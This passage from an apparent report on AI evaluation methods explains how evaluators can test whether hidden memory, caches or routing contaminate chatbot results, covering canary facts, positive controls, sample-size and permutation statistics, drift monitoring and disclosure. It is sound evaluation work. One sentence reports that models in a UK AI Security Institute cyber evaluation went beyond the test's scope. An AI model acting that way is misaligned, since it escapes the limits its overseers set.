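Faults are more difficult because the provider may need weeks to understand them, but a short preliminary notice would still help. Within three days of confirming a fault, the provider could tell evaluators which dates, models and platforms it may have affected, then correct the notice as the investigation continues. Anthropic's account of its 2025 faults gave the share of misrouted requests on several platforms, so a provider can produce this kind of information. An evaluator with 1,000 results could then estimate how many were affected, which would be about 8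 at a misrouting rate of 0.8% and about 160 at the peak rate of 16%. Eight affected results would change a failure rate by less than a percentage point, while 160 would justify rerunning the test.

Evaluators should have the same duty toward providers. OpenAI reports that on August 3 the UK's AI Security Institute told it about a cyber evaluation, begun on July 25, in which models had gone beyond the scope of the test. OpenAI wants clearer procedures for reporting such incidents. A testing contract could set the same reporting deadline for both sides. It could also require the evaluator to mark a published result as under review until the provider says whether a fault affected it.

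## How an evaluator can check isolation

An evaluator who can't get these guarantees in writing can still test for many kinds of hidden state from outside. Take a hypothetical evaluator who plans to measure how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. The provider has set up some accounts for the test, and the evaluator has bought some ordinary ones. The isolation check has seven steps:

1. Record the configuration.
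2. Plant canaries, here invented facts, in one account with memory on.
3. Ask about the canaries in new chats on that account without deleting anything. This is the positive control, a deliberate leak that shows whether the test can detect one.
4. Clear the account, wait out the provider's deletion period, and ask again. Ask the same questions on fresh accounts.
5. Send ordinary test prompts to all the accounts and compare the answers.
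6. Repeat a small part of the check during the main evaluation.
7. Repeat it on the public product after release.

One account is enough to try out the questions. The full design needs several accounts in each of six groups:

| History | Declared evaluator | Ordinary customer |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | B |
| Seeded with canaries | C | D |
| Seeded, then deleted | E | F |

Comparisons within a column test independence from history, because the identity stays the same. If A differs from E, or B differs from F, deletion did not restore a clean slate. C and D are the positive controls. Comparisons within a row test independence from identity. The main row comparison is between A and B, and comparing E with F could reveal that a provider deletes testers' data more thoroughly than other customers'.

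With a stateless API, C should already match A because earlier requests shouldn't carry over. The evaluator can create the positive control by putting a canary in the request itself.

### Recording the configuration and planting canaries

The record should include the model name, settings, plan, region, memory switches, client version and the time of each request. Client versions matter because a fault may appear in only some builds. Anthropic had trouble reproducing its idle-session bug in Claude Code partly because of an experiment that ran only on internal servers. A change in how the program displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Evaluators should therefore use the public build and leave at least one session idle for over an hour.

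Evaluators should also record whether requests go directly to the provider or through a gateway, since Sun and colleagues traced shared caches to the credentials and software along that path. They should log cached-token counts too, but these are approximate. OpenAI subtracts hidden system tokens from the count and rounds it down to a multiple of 128.

For each canary, the evaluator draws two values at random from the same list, plants one and holds the other back. If the chatbot later gives the held-back value as often as the planted one, it is guessing. The FORGETMENOT audit lacked this control.

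In a pilot that planted 12 facts, Jarin and colleagues found that most products stored more from pasted text containing memory cues than from explicit requests to remember. ChatGPT stored all 12 facts from pasted text and Claude stored nine. Pasting is therefore a good way to create a strong positive control. But the evaluator should also mention some canaries in ordinary conversation, because Copilot's deletion worked very differently for pasted and conversational canaries.

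The questions also need variety, because direct questions and tasks that require a fact don't always recover the same facts. With only saved memory left, the two had similar recovery rates across the five products, 23.8% for direct questions and 24.5% for tasks. But with all memory on, Replika revealed health details in response to tasks and never in response to the script's direct questions.

### What zero leaks can show

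Suppose the evaluator sends 300 independent probes and finds no leak. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/300, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 1%.

This assumes that every leak is visible. In the FORGETMENOT audit, direct questions recovered only 35% of the planted values from ChatGPT even while saved memory was on. If s is the share of real leaks that a probe catches, the limit becomes

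p < 3 / (n × s) = 3 / (300 × 0.35) ≈ 2.9%.

The positive control gives only an estimate of s. If it detected 21 of 60 planted values, the 95% confidence interval for s would run from about 24% to 48%. Using 24% raises the limit on the leak rate to about 4%.

Combining several kinds of probe can catch more leaks. ChatGPT's memory screen, a general question and repeated direct questions together revealed 67 of the 83 attributes at least once. If a similar set of checks for each of 300 canaries caught 81% of leaks, the limit would be about 1.2%.

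The 300 probes also have to be independent. They aren't if 30 go to each of ten cleared accounts, because deletion may succeed or fail for a whole account at once. If so, the evaluator has tested only ten deletions, and ten successes show only that the failure rate is below about 26% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Thirty accounts would lower this to about 10%. More canaries per account make a failed deletion easier to notice, but the evaluator needs more accounts to show that failures are rare.

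A single clean run is weak evidence of isolation. LatticeFlow AI's session test reports a pass after one secret fails to appear, which rules out only leak rates above 95%. The test also lacks a positive control to show that it can detect memory when memory is present. Gu and colleagues effectively had such a control in their cache audit, because they tested for caching within one account before looking for it between accounts.

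Veterinary researchers face the same problem when they try to show that a herd is free of a disease. In a review of the methods, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain that researchers can't prove this without a perfect test of every animal. They instead choose a "design prevalence", the lowest infection rate they want to detect, and calculate how likely their tests are to miss it. An evaluator can choose a leak rate in the same way. A leak that affects 1% of chats can change the overall failure rate by at most 1 percentage point, which is small if the standard error is 2.6 points.

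False positives need attention too. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* gives the chance of a positive result as

p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity),

where sensitivity is the share of real cases the test detects and specificity is the share of clean cases it correctly clears. A grader that wrongly reports a leak 1% of the time would produce about three false alarms in 300 clean probes. Meletis and colleagues note that disease programs usually investigate every positive until they confirm it or rule it out. An evaluator can do this by reading the transcript and repeating the question in new chats.

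### Comparing ordinary answers

An evaluator has to compare ordinary answers between groups as well as look for disclosed canaries, because stored information can affect a model's answers even if the model rarely discloses it. Fairoze and colleagues made 160 direct requests for secrets across eight models, and none succeeded. If those attempts were independent, the disclosure rate would be below about 1.9%. Yet their decoders recovered many of the secrets from harmless answers.

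The number of answers depends on the smallest shift worth detecting. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives standard methods for comparing two proportions. A common approximation for the number of answers per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, the chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For refusal rates of 50% and 55%, this gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 answers per group. Detecting a shift half as large takes about four times as many.

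This check works best with prompts that the chatbot refuses about half the time. A note that raises refusals from 50% to 55% multiplies the odds of refusal by 1.22. For a prompt refused 93% of the time, the same change in odds would raise the rate only to about 94.2%, and an evaluator would need about 6,500 answers per group to detect it. The evaluator can use prompts refused about half the time for the isolation check even if the main evaluation uses others.

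Finding no significant difference shows that the groups match closely only if the sample is large enough to rule out differences that matter. With 1,560 answers per group and a 50% refusal rate in both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±3.5 percentage points. If the evaluator decided in advance that differences under 5 points don't matter, this result would support treating the groups as equivalent. With 100 answers per group, the interval would be about ±14 points, which is too wide to support that conclusion.

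The evaluator can also use a two-sample test, such as Model Equality Testing, to compare the full text of the answers. Such tests can miss subtle changes. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test's power to detect lower-precision versions of smaller models stayed below 0.2 and was usually near 0.05, no better than its false-alarm rate. Refusal rates are a useful second measure because they track the behavior being evaluated.

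### Interleaving the groups in time

Alternating between the groups keeps the evaluator from mistaking the effects of an update or a busy hour for leftover memory. With many accounts, the evaluator can divide the test into short blocks and, in each block, send one prompt to every account in random order.

Some evidence suggests that the time of day affects model performance. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a dated GPT-4o snapshot the same physics task ten times every three hours for about three months and scored the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in the series and a swing of 0.139 between the highest and lowest points. A swing of that size in a refusal rate would be 13.9 percentage points, almost three times the 5-point shift in the example.

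The true effect may be smaller. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten would have a standard deviation of about 0.08 from chance alone. An analysis that searches many frequencies can mistake this noise for a rhythm, although Tschisgale and Wulff used a permutation test to guard against that. They also tested only one task on one model. Anthropic denies ever lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Interleaving takes little extra effort, so it is worth doing even if the rhythms are weak.

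### Why one account's answers may not be independent

Answers from one account can resemble each other because they share a memory, a safety record, an experimental group or a server. Server routing can also depend on the prompt. According to a guide quoted by a user in the OpenAI forum thread *Prompt caching doesn't seem to work regularly*, the system chooses a machine by hashing the start of the prompt. A hundred copies of one prompt may therefore go to the same machine.

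*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) simulates a gateway that sends 30% of 80 requests to a cheaper model. The test always detected the substitution when the gateway routed each request separately, but only 77% of the time when substitutions came in runs of about 16 requests. Ordinary confidence intervals were also unreliable with these runs. False alarms did not increase, because a gateway that makes no substitutions has no runs of them. An isolation check is more prone to false alarms, since one group of accounts may by chance be routed to a faulty server more often than another.

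The correction for correlated answers, 1 + (b − 1)ρ, applies here with b as the number of answers per account. With 20 answers per account and a ρ of 0.05, the correction is 1.95, so the evaluator would need about 3,040 answers per group instead of 1,560, and about 153 accounts to collect them.

Sending more prompts from the same accounts soon adds little information. Answers from k accounts always carry less information than k/ρ independent answers, where ρ is the correlation between answers from the same account. For ten accounts and a ρ of 0.05, that limit is 200, enough to detect a shift of about 14 percentage points from a 50% refusal rate but not a shift of 5 points. With a ρ of 0.005, the limit would be 2,000. Stevenson gives 0 to 0.05 as the typical range for non-communicable diseases, but chatbot accounts may differ, so the evaluator should estimate ρ in a pilot.

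### Permutation tests and multiple comparisons

A permutation test shows how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the observed one. Suppose four fresh accounts have refusal rates of 48%, 50%, 51% and 52%, and four cleared accounts have rates of 54%, 55%, 57% and 59%. The averages differ by 6 points. There are 70 ways to divide the eight accounts into two groups of four, and only two give a difference that large: the actual division and the same division with the labels swapped. The p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%.

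The evaluator should shuffle whole accounts, because shuffling individual answers would treat answers from the same account as independent. The test therefore needs a minimum number of accounts. With three accounts in each of two groups, there are only 20 ways to divide them, so a two-sided p-value can never be below 10%, even with thousands of answers.

Larger designs have too many divisions to list, so the evaluator samples them at random. With 999 random divisions, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that runs permutation tests, calculates sample sizes, and estimates confidence intervals by resampling whole clusters such as accounts.

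An evaluator who makes more comparisons should expect more false alarms. Comparing six groups on ten subjects would take 150 tests, because six groups form 15 pairs. Even if no groups differed, about 7.5 of those tests would be significant at the 5% level on average. Chandrahas reanalyzed a table of nine models' scores and corrected for all 36 pairwise comparisons. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighboring models were no longer significant, although each would have a p-value of about 0.02 to 0.03 in a standard uncorrected test.

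Holm's method, which Chandrahas used, limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. Suppose the evaluator chose five comparisons in advance and got p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.6. The smallest must be at most 0.05/5, the next at most 0.05/4, and so on until one fails. The first two pass, but 0.02 is above 0.05/3, so the procedure stops there.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict than Holm's. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results and would flag the first four p-values in this example. It suits a search for subjects that need a closer look, while Holm's method is better for the main claim that an account is clean.

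### Repeating the check during the test and after release

Ordinary significance tests aren't designed for evaluators who check the results daily and stop when they see a difference. *Who Drifted* (2026) applied a standard test at the 5% level after every new observation. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

The paper recommends anytime-valid tests, which control false alarms however often the evaluator checks the results. One simple version starts with a score of 1. If the known refusal rate is 50% and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 55%, each refusal multiplies the score by 0.55/0.50, or 1.1, and each non-refusal multiplies it by 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. If the rate hasn't changed, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the rate has risen to 55%, the score reaches 20 after about 600 answers on average.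 The evaluator would also need a good estimate of the original rate, and a second score to detect a fall.

A change in the grader can look like a change in the chatbot. The evaluator should therefore keep a fixed set of old answers and grade them again at each check.

Cheaper checks can run every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months, using the probabilities that some APIs report for one token. The researchers flagged a change only if the measured difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This threshold avoids most false alarms but may miss small changes. Nobody outside the providers knew which changes were real.

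Many APIs don't report token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) instead looks for "border inputs", prompts on which a model is close to switching between two answers, and monitors how often each answer comes up. The method detected subtle changes at a thirtieth of the cost of the next-best text-only method, and the paper also tests it on 131 endpoints. When such a check signals a possible change, the evaluator can run the full comparison and analyze the answers from before and after the change separately.

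After release, the evaluator repeats the ordinary-customer groups on the public product, adding some new prompts in case the provider has adapted to the old ones. If the results differ from the pre-release results, model identity tests can help show whether the system changed.

### What the protocol cannot exclude

A provider that recognizes both the canaries and the ordinary accounts can give clean answers to both. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* treats this selective honesty as a separate threat from sticky routing, and a harder one. To detect it, an embedded evaluator would have to check the provider's routing records.

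Hidden state may also affect only rare prompts. If a stored note affects one prompt in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that none of 300 different prompts will trigger it. Evaluators can choose prompts close to the subjects of the planted facts, much as the disease programs that Meletis and colleagues describe test the animals most likely to carry an infection. Evaluators would still miss a trigger that nobody thought of. They would see such cases if the provider listed the stored information used for each request, including by filters and routers.

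Some data may affect only later systems. A provider could remove a canary from an account but leave a copy in a dataset for training the next model, and no test of the current model would find it. A deletion record would have to cover every system that holds a copy.

When requests pass through a gateway, the evaluator also needs to know whether the gateway changed them. *AEX* (2026) proposes attaching a signed receipt to each API answer. The receipt would link the answer to the request and record any changes that services along the way made to either. The signature would prove who issued the receipt, but a dishonest company could still sign a false one.

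### What an evaluation report should disclose

Published chatbot studies often leave out details about the model they tested. The systematic review *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* found that none of the studies it covered described the model in enough detail for others to reproduce the experiment.

Some studies describe their sessions, and their methods differ widely. For *Comparative performance of ChatGPT, Gemini, and Deepseek on endodontic exam questions*, a researcher entered all the questions in one language in a single continuous session, so earlier questions could influence later answers. *Performance of large language models on veterinary undergraduate multiple-choice examinations* used new accounts but sent the questions in batches of five.

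Private browsing can give false reassurance to an evaluator who is logged in, because it removes browser data but not memory on the provider's servers. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions* used private browsing while logged in, though it acknowledges that its precautions may not have eliminated personalization. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* took the safer approach of signing out of personal accounts, and it used a separate session for every prompt.

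A report on a commercial model should disclose:

- **Access:** the product or API, the plan and region, and whether requests went directly to the provider or through a gateway.
- **Accounts:** how many there were, how old they were, whether the provider knew they belonged to a tester, and how many answers came from each.
- **Memory:** every memory and personalization setting, what the accounts held before the test, and how long the evaluator waited after deleting anything.
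- **Sessions:** whether each prompt had a new chat, the order of the prompts, and whether agent runs shared files, caches or online accounts.
- **Configuration:** the model name, client version, dates and times, backend labels, and any known changes or faults.
- **Isolation check:** the number of independent probes, the positive control's catch rate, the resulting limit on leaks, and the difference between groups with its confidence interval. If the evaluator ran no check, the report should say so.
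- **Interruptions:** bans, extra safety checks, rerouted requests, and any answers the evaluator excluded.
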